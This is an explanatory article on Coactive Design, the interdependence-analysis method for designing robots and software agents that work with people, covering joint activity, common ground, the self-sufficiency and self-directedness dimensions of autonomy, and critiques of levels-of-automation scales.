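# Coactive Design and Interdependence Analysis for Human-Machine Teams

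## Joint activity, interdependence and the origins of the method

Coactive Design is a method for designing robots and software agents that work together with people. The designer first asks how the people and machines in a task depend on one another, then uses the answer to decide what the machine should be able to do. The main tool is the interdependence analysis table, which breaks a task into steps and shows who can perform each step and who could help. The designer uses the table to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the others. The developers meant the name to convey all the dictionary meanings of "coactive", which include joint action, a restraining force, and the reciprocal effects, such as symbiosis, that occur in an ecological community.

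Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola developed the method with Catholijn Jonker and Birna van Riemsdijk of Delft University of Technology and Maarten Sierhuis, then at Carnegie Mellon's Silicon Valley campus. Johnson was also a doctoral student at Delft. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2010 workshop paper, *Coactive Design: Why Interdependence Must Shape Autonomy*. Their *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) argued against using levels of autonomy to measure human-machine teams, and their *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012) reported an experiment with students. Their 2014 paper, also titled *Coactive Design*, presented the full method, with its table and procedure, and described how they had used it in a simulated disaster-response competition.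 Later work built the table into running software.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

The most direct way to use a robot is teleoperation, in which a person operates the machine by hand from a distance. At the opposite extreme, the machine does the whole task without intervention. Before Coactive Design, most research on human-robot systems looked for a workable point between the two.

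Function allocation is the oldest of these approaches. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, working on air traffic control, listed what humans do better and what machines do better. Designers could then assign each function of a system to whichever did it better. Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and monitors them, and each machine ideally finishes its task without further help. Sheridan and William Verplank worked on the idea in a 1978 study of underwater robots, which also produced the well-known scale of ten levels from full human control to full machine control.

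A fixed division of labour can't adapt when the best performer for a task changes with the situation. Adjustable autonomy lets the system shift tasks between person and machine during the work. Researchers have also used other names for much the same idea, including sliding autonomy and adaptive automation. The IHMC group had built such systems for years before 2010. By its own account, the hard part was deciding what to adjust and when, because a change in one place had effects elsewhere that were hard to predict.

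Function allocation, supervisory control and adjustable autonomy all settle who does what. Johnson and colleagues object that this leaves out coordination, a point they take from the organisation theorists James March, Herbert Simon and Harold Guetzkow. The three wrote of the assignment problem that "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated", because every task already has an owner. In practice, what one party should do next depends on what another has done, is doing or has failed to do. Handing over a task also changes the work that remains. In *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) compare automation to a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. The adult may have just as much work as before, but the work is now watching the child.

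The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that critics, including Bradshaw, have faulted scales of automation for focusing on a fixed allocation of functions and for treating people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley reject these criticisms. They argue that the scales clarify what "semi-autonomous" means by showing the various ways a person and a machine can share control of a function, and that they let researchers study the effects on workload and awareness systematically. The criticism about fixed allocation is weak when applied to adjustable autonomy, which is meant to let the allocation change. A narrower criticism still holds, because even when a handover is perfectly timed, the designer still has to work out what the two parties need to know about each other before, during and after it.

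Terrence Fong's collaborative control, an earlier approach described in his 2001 thesis, had already gone partly beyond allocation. A robot trying to navigate could ask a person questions such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?". If no answer came in time, the robot made the decision itself. The person and robot thus took part in the same act of perceiving or judging, and the person's help was useful but not necessary. Coactive Design extends this arrangement so that the machine may also help the person.

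### Joint activity and common ground

The developers turned to linguistics to explain what allocation leaves out. In his 1996 book *Using Language*, Herbert Clark treated conversation as something two people do together, and observed that a person's mental processes can differ between individual and joint action even when the behaviour looks the same. His example is a musician who plays a piece solo and then as part of a duet. In joint activity, what one party does depends on what another does, usually in both directions and over a sustained series of actions.

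Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's account from conversation to relay races, road traffic and the coaching of high-school football in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, published as a book chapter in 2005. They define joint activity by two criteria: the parties must intend to work together, and their work must be interdependent. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel, not jointly. Army units that keep to a common schedule but have no further influence on one another also fail to qualify. The parties do not need a shared goal. Drivers on a motorway have no common destination and will probably never meet, but each relies on the others to behave in certain ways.

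A usually tacit agreement, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, holds such an activity together. The parties agree to support coordination, give up some short-term goals for its sake, repair misunderstandings, and tell the others if they intend to drop out. Suppose Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he does not know the way. Alice then has to drive more slowly and avoid dashing through gaps in the traffic or taking complicated short cuts. If a third person made the arrangement and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed to it, he may take her detour through side streets as a sign that she is lost and stop following her. Alice then circles back to look for him.

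To coordinate, the parties must be able to predict and redirect one another, and they need common ground. Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. It lets a relay runner say only "stick" as she reaches her teammate, who understands that the baton is coming and puts a hand back for it. The parties bring some of it with them, such as training and the conventions of their trade. The rest comes from what happened earlier in the activity and from the present state of the work, which everyone can inspect. Common ground decays because people see different things and interpret them differently, so Klein and colleagues treat it as a process of testing and repair rather than something a team either has or lacks.

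The failure they describe in most detail begins when party A wrongly believes that party B knows something. B does not realize he is supposed to know it, so he never asks, and A takes the silence as confirmation. In one of their cases, a speaker named Gary asks an assistant to send his "presentation" to Dave, a colleague who will give the talk in Vienna in his place. She sends only the slides, but Gary had also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate text file. He discovers the omission by chance the day before Dave leaves.

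In a cockpit experiment by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which the chapter retells, a machine produced the same failure with more at stake. The pilot entered altitude limits for an approach to one runway, and air traffic control then switched the flight to the parallel runway. A human copilot would have kept the limits in mind, since they still applied. The flight software deleted them when the pilot entered the new runway, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots in the simulation, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the other 14, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. The software had done its allocated job, and in this sense the division of labour was intact.

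### The ten challenges

The same line of work led to a short and much-cited article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich. It restates the conditions for joint activity as demands on an "agent", meaning a robot or a piece of software that acts with some independence:

1. An agent must be able to enter into a Basic Compact, which includes signalling when it cannot do its part.
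2. It must model what the other participants intend and are doing, for example whether one of them has run into trouble.
3. People and agents must be able to predict one another.
4. People must be able to direct the agent.
5. The agent must make its status and intentions obvious to its teammates.
6. It must observe and interpret the signals that they give about theirs.
7. It must be able to negotiate goals when the situation changes.
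8. The technology for planning and autonomy must leave room for give-and-take, with every plan open to revision.
9. The agent must help to manage attention, pointing out what matters without burying it under minor messages.
10. Every member of the team must help to keep the costs of coordination down.

Several of these conflict with each other. For example, an agent that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder for that operator to predict. Managing attention is also difficult. When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, who may then have to take over suddenly when it reaches the limit of its authority. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a set threshold, but a rigid threshold tends to trigger the alarm either so early that it becomes a nuisance or too late to be useful.

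Klein, Woods and colleagues did not expect machines to meet all ten demands. They judged that no automation available in 2004 or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other. At best, they thought, an agent might one day join a team the way a young child or a novice does, literal-minded and with little sense of nuance. They also cited Charles Billings and Woods's view that this asymmetry between people and machines will always make human-agent teams difficult to design.

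A list like this gives an engineer little to build from, because it names the qualities of a good teammate but not which of them a particular robot needs for a particular job, or at which step. Johnson and colleagues make this criticism of teamwork research in general, and Coactive Design is their attempt to address it. They group most of the ten challenges under observability, predictability and directability, and regard the eighth as part of the whole approach. They do not address the tenth directly. They say only that interdependence analysis helps designers spend effort where it is likely to be useful, which does little to explain how much effort coordination itself takes.

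### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

The developers needed stricter terms to turn joint activity into something a designer can tabulate. Other authors had used "dependence" and "interdependence" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. The 2014 definitions start from capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an entity needs to perform an activity competently by itself. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to store the refrigerator's location, plan a path to it, avoid obstacles, open the door, distinguish one can from another and grasp the right one. It also needs enough battery charge and speed. A robot with every necessary skill still lacks the capacity to deliver the soda in 30 seconds if it cannot move fast enough.

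For a given activity in a given context, an entity is dependent if it lacks any of the required capacity and independent if it has all of it. Neither definition refers to another party, so the soda robot with a flat battery is dependent even in an empty building.

For Johnson and colleagues, interdependence consists of the complementary relationships through which the parties to a joint activity manage dependencies, whether these are required or merely opportunistic. This is stricter than the dictionary definition, which is mutual dependence. Most of the method depends on a possibility this definition allows, that a machine can be fully independent, in the sense of able to do its task alone, and still have interdependent relationships with the people around it.

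"Complementary" means that both sides have to contribute something to the relationship. When an engine and a cargo car jointly carry freight from one place to another, the car relies on the engine to move it, and the engine relies on the car to hold the freight. The coupling between them has to fit and bear the load at both ends. Without this joint activity, the two would not be interdependent, because the engine can move without the car.

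The coupling is the useful part of the analogy for a designer. In the workshop paper, Johnson and colleagues describe it as giving and taking. If one party needs to know another's status, the other must be able to report it. If a person is to help a robot navigate, the navigation algorithm must accept outside guidance, because even a capable helper is no use to a recipient that cannot take in the help.

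Every interdependence relationship has a reason, which may be a missing capacity or a rule about who may do what, and a remedy, which is the mechanism the designer supplies. The remedy can create new dependencies. A guide dog compensates for a blind person's lack of sight, but somebody then has to tell the dog where to go, a need that exists only because of the dog. Meeting that need may require another mechanism with dependencies of its own. Similarly, an engineer who automates a step to relieve an operator may find that the operator now needs a display to follow the automation.

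Clark and Klein had said that common ground consists of pertinent knowledge, but this definition does not specify which knowledge is pertinent. Johnson and colleagues propose that pertinence depends on these interdependence relationships, so a team needs to share only what the parties require to support one another in the activity.

### Required and opportunistic interdependence

The developers call a dependency hard when the activity cannot go ahead without it. A robot that must enter a room with one door has a hard dependence on that door. If the room has two doors, the robot's dependence on each is soft, because either will do. Interdependence is likewise either required or opportunistic. It is required when one party lacks a capacity that another must supply, as with the cargo car. It is opportunistic when the performer could manage alone but would work faster or more reliably with help.

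Much opportunistic interdependence consists of information that nobody strictly needs, such as when a colleague mentions that she is running late or that it has started to rain, or tells someone to watch their step. Offering to pick up a prescription on the way past the chemist is also opportunistic. Robotics had understandably concentrated on required relationships, because a robot does not work at all without them.

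James D. Thompson had already published a classification of interdependence in organisation theory in 1967. In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes a separate part to the whole and draws support from it. In sequential interdependence, one unit relies on the output of another, and in reciprocal interdependence, each relies on the other's output. Two robots that each search their own half of a building have pooled interdependence. Their interdependence is sequential if one can only search rooms that the other has unlocked, and reciprocal if the unlocking robot also needs the searcher's map to find the next door.

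Thompson's types all concern the way one unit's output affects another. A message such as "I'm running late" is not an output in this sense, and the recipient's task does not consume it. Johnson and colleagues therefore added a further type in 2010, which they called supportive interdependence. They ranked pooled interdependence as low, because the contributions help without being essential, and sequential and reciprocal interdependence as high, but noted that supportive interdependence is hard to rank. A progress report might fall anywhere in that range, depending on the circumstances. By 2014 they considered Thompson's types relevant but too coarse for a person and a machine working closely on one task, and they relied mainly on the distinction between required and opportunistic interdependence.

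The workshop paper also draws attention to monitoring. If one party depends on another for a resource, or on the timing of another's action, somebody has to notice when the resource is free or the action is over. A robot waiting for a lift can watch the doors or listen for a bell. Either way, the lift has to make its state detectable, so the robot's hard dependency on the lift also creates a need for information.

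Johnson and colleagues ran a small pilot study to see how much of real teamwork is opportunistic. They used Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop-off area in a prescribed order. Each player can see only the room they are in. Twelve people took part, in all-human teams of two to eight, and they could talk freely. Although the game has only two basic tasks, finding a block and delivering one, typically about 60 per cent of the communication was updates on progress or block locations that the players could have done without. As the required order of colours became more complex, this share rose, and the players went from talking mostly about block locations and who should do what to talking mostly about progress.

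The researchers called these results too early for firm conclusions. The study shows that people volunteer a great deal of optional information when their work is closely interdependent, but it did not measure whether teams that did so performed better. The method's developers believe that they do. In 2014 they wrote that how a team handles soft interdependence often distinguishes great teams from good ones, but they based this on their own experience and gave no data.

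## Describing a machine's autonomy on two dimensions

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomous." Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine can do a given task without help, and self-directedness is the degree to which it is free from outside control while doing the task.

In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues illustrate self-sufficiency with the Roomba, a household robot that vacuums a room without assistance. They illustrate low self-directedness with the Mars rover, which NASA engineers controlled tightly. Each example covers only one dimension. An owner who switches on a Roomba and leaves the house also gives it considerable freedom within that room, and the engineers' tight control of the rover does not show how much of the work it could have done alone.

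A description of a machine's autonomy on either dimension must specify the task and the situation. For example, a robot may be able to find its own way around an office but nowhere else, and its owner may let it roam the corridors but not the laboratory.

### Ability, permission and delegation

Bradshaw and colleagues set out the two dimensions in 2004, calling self-sufficiency the descriptive dimension of autonomy and self-directedness the prescriptive dimension. In the 2014 account of the method, Johnson and colleagues connect the descriptive dimension to capacity and the prescriptive dimension to outside regulation of the machine, such as a delegation, a chain of authority or the need to coordinate with somebody else.

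The 2010 workshop paper by Johnson and colleagues also credits Cristiano Castelfranchi, of Italy's National Research Council. It reports that he called the ability to manage alone "independence" and the freedom to do so "autonomy of delegation", and that he regarded both as kinds of social autonomy.

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes several ways a client can delegate a task to a contractor, either of which may be a person or a machine. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only carries it out, as when someone tells a robot to turn left and roll forward four metres. In open delegation, the client specifies only a result, such as a can of soda on the desk, and the contractor has to find a plan and sometimes choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi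 call this freedom to decide "discretion".

The client can also leave the timing open by telling the contractor to act if it judges that the need has arisen. Someone may then have to check that the job was done properly. The client can keep that duty, give it to the contractor or a third party, or drop it. Self-directedness therefore consists of several permissions, and a machine may have some without the others. For example, a robot might be free to choose its route but not its departure time.

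Clients often have to delegate openly because they lack the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify every step. But a contractor that can solve problems for itself follows instructions less literally, so the result is more likely to differ from what the client had in mind. The contractor may even do more than the client asked, or change the plan because it thinks it has found a better way to meet the client's needs. A machine can therefore exercise more freedom than anyone meant to give it.

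### How the boundary of the task changes the answer

The Urban Challenge was a 2007 competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which driverless cars had to find their way over a set course. People described the cars as "fully autonomous", but Johnson and colleagues point out that this was true only for driving the course. The same cars might have been far from autonomous at a related task, such as going to the shop and bringing back groceries.

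The task can also be defined more narrowly. Several entries completed only parts of the course, and some could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. An observer might call such a car semi-autonomous, which means only that it could not do everything by itself. If the task is redefined as following an empty road, the same car is fully autonomous. Johnson and colleagues conclude that virtually any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. They therefore treat autonomy as a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, likewise call it a "relational and situated notion", because an agent is always autonomous from someone or something, with respect to a particular resource and goal.

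This argument gives a designer a reason to decide what the task is before describing the machine, because otherwise it is easy to shrink the task until the machine can do all of it. Dividing a task into small parts is still useful, and the method's table depends on it, because it shows that the car needs help with traffic but not with steering. It is a mistake to count only the parts the machine can do, because somebody still has to do the rest.

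### The four failures

In their 2012 article, Johnson and colleagues draw the two dimensions as a square. Self-sufficiency increases from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top. Each corner has a characteristic failure:

- **Burden** is at the bottom left, where the machine can do little alone and has little freedom. A person has to supply most of the decisions and much of the skill, as in teleoperation.
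- **Over-trust** is at the top left. The machine has more freedom than its abilities justify, so it makes mistakes that nobody is in a position to stop.
- **Under-use** is at the bottom right. The machine could do the task reliably, but people keep directing or approving steps that do not need their attention.
- **Opacity** is at the top right. The machine is competent and free to act, but the people working with it cannot keep sufficiently aware of what it is doing or about to do.

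Function allocation largely means judging where a machine belongs on the horizontal axis, while adjustable autonomy moves it along the vertical axis. The workshop paper describes the development of uncrewed aircraft as addressing the two dimensions in turn. Engineers first made the aircraft self-sufficient at tasks such as stable flight and following waypoints. Once the aircraft were reliable enough, the question became what their operators were willing to let them do alone. Plans for several aircraft to work as a team with their operators then raised a question that neither dimension covers.

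Over-trust and under-use are both mismatches between a machine's freedom and its abilities. Giving the machine as much freedom as its abilities warrant corrects them, but machines that satisfy this rule lie along the diagonal between two other failures, burden and opacity. A designer who improves a machine and extends its freedom at the same pace moves it away from burden and towards opacity.

### Why matching does not cure opacity

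Matching determines whether the machine should act alone, but it does not give the machine's partners the information they need for their own work. In Sarter and Woods's cockpit experiment, the flight software had the authority to change the flight plan and did so as designed, but several pilots did not notice that it had deleted their altitude limits.

Researchers had described the problem under other names well before 2012. Donald Norman wrote of "silent automation" in 1990, and Woods and Sarter later used the phrase "automation surprises". Johnson and colleagues also cite a 2007 field study by Kristen Stubbs and colleagues of people working with a remote rover, in which lack of transparency became the biggest problem as the rover's autonomy increased. Johnson's group uses "opacity" broadly. It can include difficulty in predicting or directing the machine as well as missing information,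 so a better display may solve only part of the problem.

A machine can be high on both dimensions without causing trouble if nobody else's work depends on it, like a Roomba in an empty house. Opacity becomes a serious problem in joint activity, where a partner has to decide what to do next based on what the machine is doing. It also matters when the machine fails, because a teammate who has lost track of it is poorly placed to help. Johnson and colleagues argue that robots will always be imperfect and will sometimes fail in unexpected ways, and that once autonomy has failed, more autonomy cannot fix the problem but a teammate sometimes can.

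The workshop paper therefore adds a third axis, which measures how well a machine supports interdependence. This axis has two parts, the machine's ability to help others who depend on it and its ability to accept help when it depends on them. Fong's collaborative control developed the second ability. The third axis does not measure how much help a machine needs, because the other two axes already capture that.

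The square is slightly misleading in placing opacity at one corner. A teleoperated robot with a poor camera is opaque to its operator despite having almost no autonomy of either kind, and a highly autonomous machine that reports its intentions clearly may not be opaque at all. The top right corner is better understood as where opacity is the main remaining danger, because the person no longer takes part in each step and so no longer learns about it automatically. Johnson and colleagues tested this prediction in Blocks World for Teams, using an agent that never made mistakes.

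### Placing a machine and moving it

A robot that fetches cans of soda in an office has to drive to the refrigerator and pick out the right can. If it completes 99 drives in 100 without help but has to wait for its owner's approval at every doorway, it is under-used for driving. If it picks the right can only six times in ten but its owner lets it choose and deliver a can without any check, it is over-trusted for picking.

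A single rating of the robot's autonomy would not show that its two faults need opposite remedies. If the owner gave it more freedom, it would drive better but still bring the wrong cans. Each change below starts from the original arrangement.

| Subtask | Change | Movement on the diagram | Likely failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The owner drops the approvals at doorways | Up | Opacity |
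| Driving | A power cut leaves the corridor too dark for the robot's camera | Left | Burden |
| Picking | The owner insists on approving every can | Down | Burden |
| Picking | New software raises the success rate to 99 in 100 | Right | Opacity |

Changing the robot's permissions moves it vertically, and changes in its reliability or surroundings move it horizontally. One can easily change without the other. If the corridor goes dark after the owner has stopped requiring approvals, the robot becomes over-trusted at driving, even though nobody has changed the machine or the rules. The same would happen if its battery ran low. An assessment made at installation can therefore be out of date within an hour.

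The owner also learned where the robot was from each request for approval at a doorway. Without the requests, she may not know whether it is on its way back or stuck behind a chair, and she may go to the refrigerator herself. The robot could instead send a short message at each doorway and carry on without waiting for an answer. This would improve its support for interdependence without changing its self-sufficiency or self-directedness.

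### Whether the dimensions are independent and measurable

Johnson and colleagues call the capability to perform a task and the authority to perform it orthogonal, meaning that a machine's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other. This seems right conceptually, since a machine can have any combination of high or low capability and high or low authority. In practice the two affect each other. People usually grant more authority to machines that have proved reliable, and they have little chance to learn whether a machine is reliable if it never acts alone. Open delegation also requires particular abilities, because a machine that cannot plan can make little use of permission to choose its own plan.

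The definitions also overlap in places. The workshop paper defines self-directedness as freedom from outside constraints, "whether social or environmental". A locked door that a robot cannot open is an environmental constraint, so it would lower the robot's self-directedness. It would also lower the robot's self-sufficiency, because the robot lacks the key or the skill to get through. The overlap largely disappears if self-directedness covers only control by other parties, as the paper's description of the axis as "freedom from outside control" suggests. The locked door would then lower only the robot's self-sufficiency, while a rule against opening it would lower its self-directedness.

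Self-directedness can still be hard to judge. Johnson and colleagues consider a machine that lists the options, selects one and carries it out, but only when a person requests each stage and approves the selection. It is at level six on a ten-level scale, so it might be called semi-autonomous. They judge it fully autonomous in self-sufficiency, because it can do all the work, and not at all autonomous in self-directedness, because it acts only when the person tells it to. The second judgement seems too strict, because the machine still decides which option to propose, and Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition counts that as discretion.

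None of the four papers by Johnson and colleagues gives a unit for either dimension. The axes run from low to high, where high self-sufficiency means doing the task reliably without assistance and high self-directedness means having authority over one's own actions. For self-sufficiency, a designer could count how often the machine succeeds without help in a specified setting. Self-directedness is harder to quantify. If one robot may choose only its route and another only its departure time, it is not obvious which has more freedom. A list of the decisions each machine may make alone would be more informative than a score.

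Existing measures tend to mix the two dimensions. Holly Yanco's scale rates a robot by the percentage of the work in which a person intervenes, with full teleoperation counting as 100 per cent. Johnson and colleagues object that this percentage is very subjective except at the extremes, and that the scale assumes people intervene only when the robot is unable to continue. An anxious supervisor who keeps interrupting a capable robot would make it look less able than it is. Daniel Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed neglect tolerance, the time a person can ignore a robot on a given task before it becomes unproductive. Johnson and colleagues used it to help rank the versions of the agent in their experiment. Neglect tolerance is practical because it is a length of time, but it can be the same whether a robot stops because it is stuck or because it must wait for permission.

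### Other accounts with several dimensions

A systematic review by Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer, *Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems*, found no common understanding of what makes a system autonomous. Work on human-machine teams shows more agreement. *Autonomy Reconsidered* finds that definitions repeatedly combine a robot's capability with its relationship to a human partner. This is close to Bradshaw's two dimensions, although a relationship can involve much more than permission.

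Castelfranchi divided autonomy more finely, treating every resource or power an agent needs to perceive and act as a possible dimension of dependence. The workshop paper's version of his list includes information, interpretation, know-how, planning, reasoning, monitoring and skill. An agent might have the skill to carry out a plan but depend on someone else for the information the plan is based on. A designer can learn more about what kind of help to provide from this breakdown than from a single rating for self-sufficiency, though completing it for every task takes more work. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that joining a group can limit an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent new powers and resources.

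*Autonomy Reconsidered* quotes an operational definition of autonomy by Maaike Harbers, Marieke Peeters and Mark Neerincx that has three qualities: the time between interactions, the robot's obedience and its informativeness. Obedience bears on self-directedness, and the time between interactions resembles neglect tolerance, but informativeness fits neither of Bradshaw's two dimensions. Harbers and colleagues count it as part of autonomy, whereas Johnson and colleagues would place it on their third axis, so a capable but silent robot could get different autonomy ratings under the two schemes.

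## Why the method does not begin with a level of autonomy

For decades, researchers usually described a machine that shares work with a person by giving it a single rank on a scale from full human control to full machine control. They call this rank a level of autonomy or a level of automation, which mean much the same thing. In a 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues gave six reasons not to base a design on such a level. Automation specialists have since disagreed about how much of that criticism is justified.

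### The ten levels and the table behind them

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Many undersea jobs differed each time, so fixed automation could not do them. Sheridan and Verplank also judged that nobody yet had, or knew how to build, a robot that could do such jobs alone. Designers therefore needed to consider arrangements between manual control and full autonomy. Sheridan later wrote in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was meant to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not.

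Most readers know the scale from a short list that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
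7. It acts automatically and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything, acts alone and ignores the person.

The original table was three pages long, and its title restricted it to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". Beside each level's description, one column listed the human's actions and another the computer's, with arrows between them showing how each action depended on another. The actions came from a small set: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what happened. The short list kept only the descriptions, all of which begin with the computer.

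Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a version with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital monitor, for example, might collect and analyse a patient's readings automatically but leave the decision and the treatment to a nurse. The ten-level list in their paper covers only some of these stages, since its title, as reproduced in MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, refers to "Decision and Action Selection". The researchers advised designers to judge a proposed design mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of acting on a wrong decision.

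### The six objections

Johnson and colleagues first object that the scale ranks different kinds of behaviour together. Getting options is reasoning, selecting one is a decision, and starting it is an action. One party could do all three alone, so they are task work. Requesting, approving and telling need two parties and are a simple form of teamwork. A scale that mixes all of these encourages designers to assume that a machine can take over a human activity without changing the rest of the work. The four stages answer part of this objection by separating the kinds of task work, but they leave out the teamwork.

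The order of the levels is also doubtful. Reprints of the short list often label level 1 "low" and level 10 "high", as if each step up meant more autonomy. Getting options is near the bottom, but a computer that filters the options can control the outcome if the person has no other way to find out what they were. A route planner that leaves out the best road has in effect made part of the driver's decision. Starting an action is also not always more important than reporting one, because that depends on what the machine starts and what it has to report.

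Their third objection is that a level has meaning only for a particular activity. Level 10 originally meant full autonomy in one decisive step, but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. The table also assumes that the human is always a supervisor who starts the work and has to monitor it, because only the human can request options and only the computer can report back. It has no row for a robot that asks a person for options, as in Fong's collaborative control.

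The fourth objection is that the levels oversimplify work, especially by treating it as a sequence when much of it happens at the same time. At level 6 the computer informs the human in time for the human to stop it. The human must be watching while the computer works, yet the table includes no behaviour for stopping it. It would be easy to add one, but harder to use a list of separate steps to describe work that two parties do continuously, such as when a person steers a robot arm while the robot limits the force.

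The last two objections are about what designers need. Many of the difficulties in building human-machine teams, including most of the ten challenges of 2004, require machines that people can direct, understand and predict, and raising a machine's level of autonomy gives it none of these qualities. The scale also gives designers little help in choosing a level. They can only build a system, try it, build another and compare the results. The four-stage version includes a recommendation to measure human performance, which Johnson and colleagues welcome, but they doubt that the level then adds more than a label.

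### One machine at level 6

Johnson and colleagues illustrated these objections with a machine that lists options, selects one and carries it out, but only when a person asks it to. They based the example on level 6 and added the reporting behaviour from level 8, so the person can also ask afterwards what happened. The machine is partly autonomous if judged by its level on the scale, fully autonomous if judged by its self-sufficiency and, in their view, not autonomous at all if judged by its self-directedness.

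The last verdict depends on the diagram, where the machine needs approval before it starts, which is level 5 on the short list. At level 6 the person has only a veto, so the machine goes ahead unless the person objects, which gives it some freedom. Even then, the machine would rate much higher on self-sufficiency than on self-directedness, and the number six would not show the difference.

They then redrew the example with two more columns, one for what the human needs from the computer and one for what the computer needs from the human. To approve an action, the person needs to know what it is, the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. To start the action, the computer needs the approval and any constraints. Before that, the person may need the options ranked, and the computer may need to know the person's preferences.

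Suppose a designer now lets the computer select an option after getting the list, without waiting for a request. This might count as a higher level on the scale. The extra columns show that the person can no longer influence the choice before the computer makes it, and no longer sees the alternatives. The designer can then decide whether the time saved justifies these losses, or have the computer show the list again without making it wait.

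Johnson and colleagues claim that interdependence gives designers "a great deal of predictive power", but the example supports a more modest claim. It shows which relationships a change would remove, but not how much the team's performance would rise or fall, and the article reports no measurements.

### The Defense Science Board and the seven myths

In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, recount that several organisations had advised the task force on how levels could guide new designs. Its members, who included retired senior officers, technologists and academics, unanimously found the definitions irrelevant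 to the real problems.

The task force's main complaint was that people had turned a 1970s description into a development plan. Readers took the levels as separate milestones of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle operates at one level at a time. In practice, a mission consists of many changing functions, some simultaneous, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone might hold its height automatically while its operator aims the camera by hand, and a single level for the drone would describe neither function. The task force accepted that the levels had been useful for describing what was going on inside a system, so its criticism was narrower than that of Johnson and colleagues.

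Bradshaw and colleagues used the report as an occasion for a wider criticism of seven myths about autonomy. Two of the myths directly concern scales: that autonomy has a single dimension, and that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning. Two more concern where autonomy resides: that it is a component, or "widget", which an engineer can add to a system, and that an "autonomous system" is autonomous in general. A thermostat, for example, works well in a house but was not designed to measure outdoor temperatures in Antarctica.

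The remaining three beliefs are about what happens as machines improve: that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate, that machines simply replace or multiply human abilities, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues counter the first by pointing out that military drones, NASA's rovers and disaster-inspection robots all relied on experts in crucial roles. They also cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work, so people do not end up with less to do.

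The article concedes that minimising human involvement can be a sensible goal, for example in some manufacturing jobs. It is a polemic that relies mostly on examples and earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its argument about scales is largely a shorter version of the 2011 one, so it does not independently confirm the earlier article. The Defense Science Board's verdict carries more weight here because it came from outside the group that developed Coactive Design.

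### The defence of levels in 2018

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber on levels of automation, with commentaries by other specialists. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He also accepted that experiments on individual levels had produced inconsistent results.

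Kaber nevertheless wanted to improve the scales and keep using them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's critical commentary in the same issue, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, his two main reasons were that levels are handy and that researchers should not discard the best tool they can offer designers before they have a replacement. He proposed studying how people respond at each level and building more detailed frameworks from the findings, and he summarised this proposal again in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). He applied it to the driving levels of SAE, the automotive engineering society. At level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions, he specified more human involvement in navigation and monitoring than the SAE definition does.

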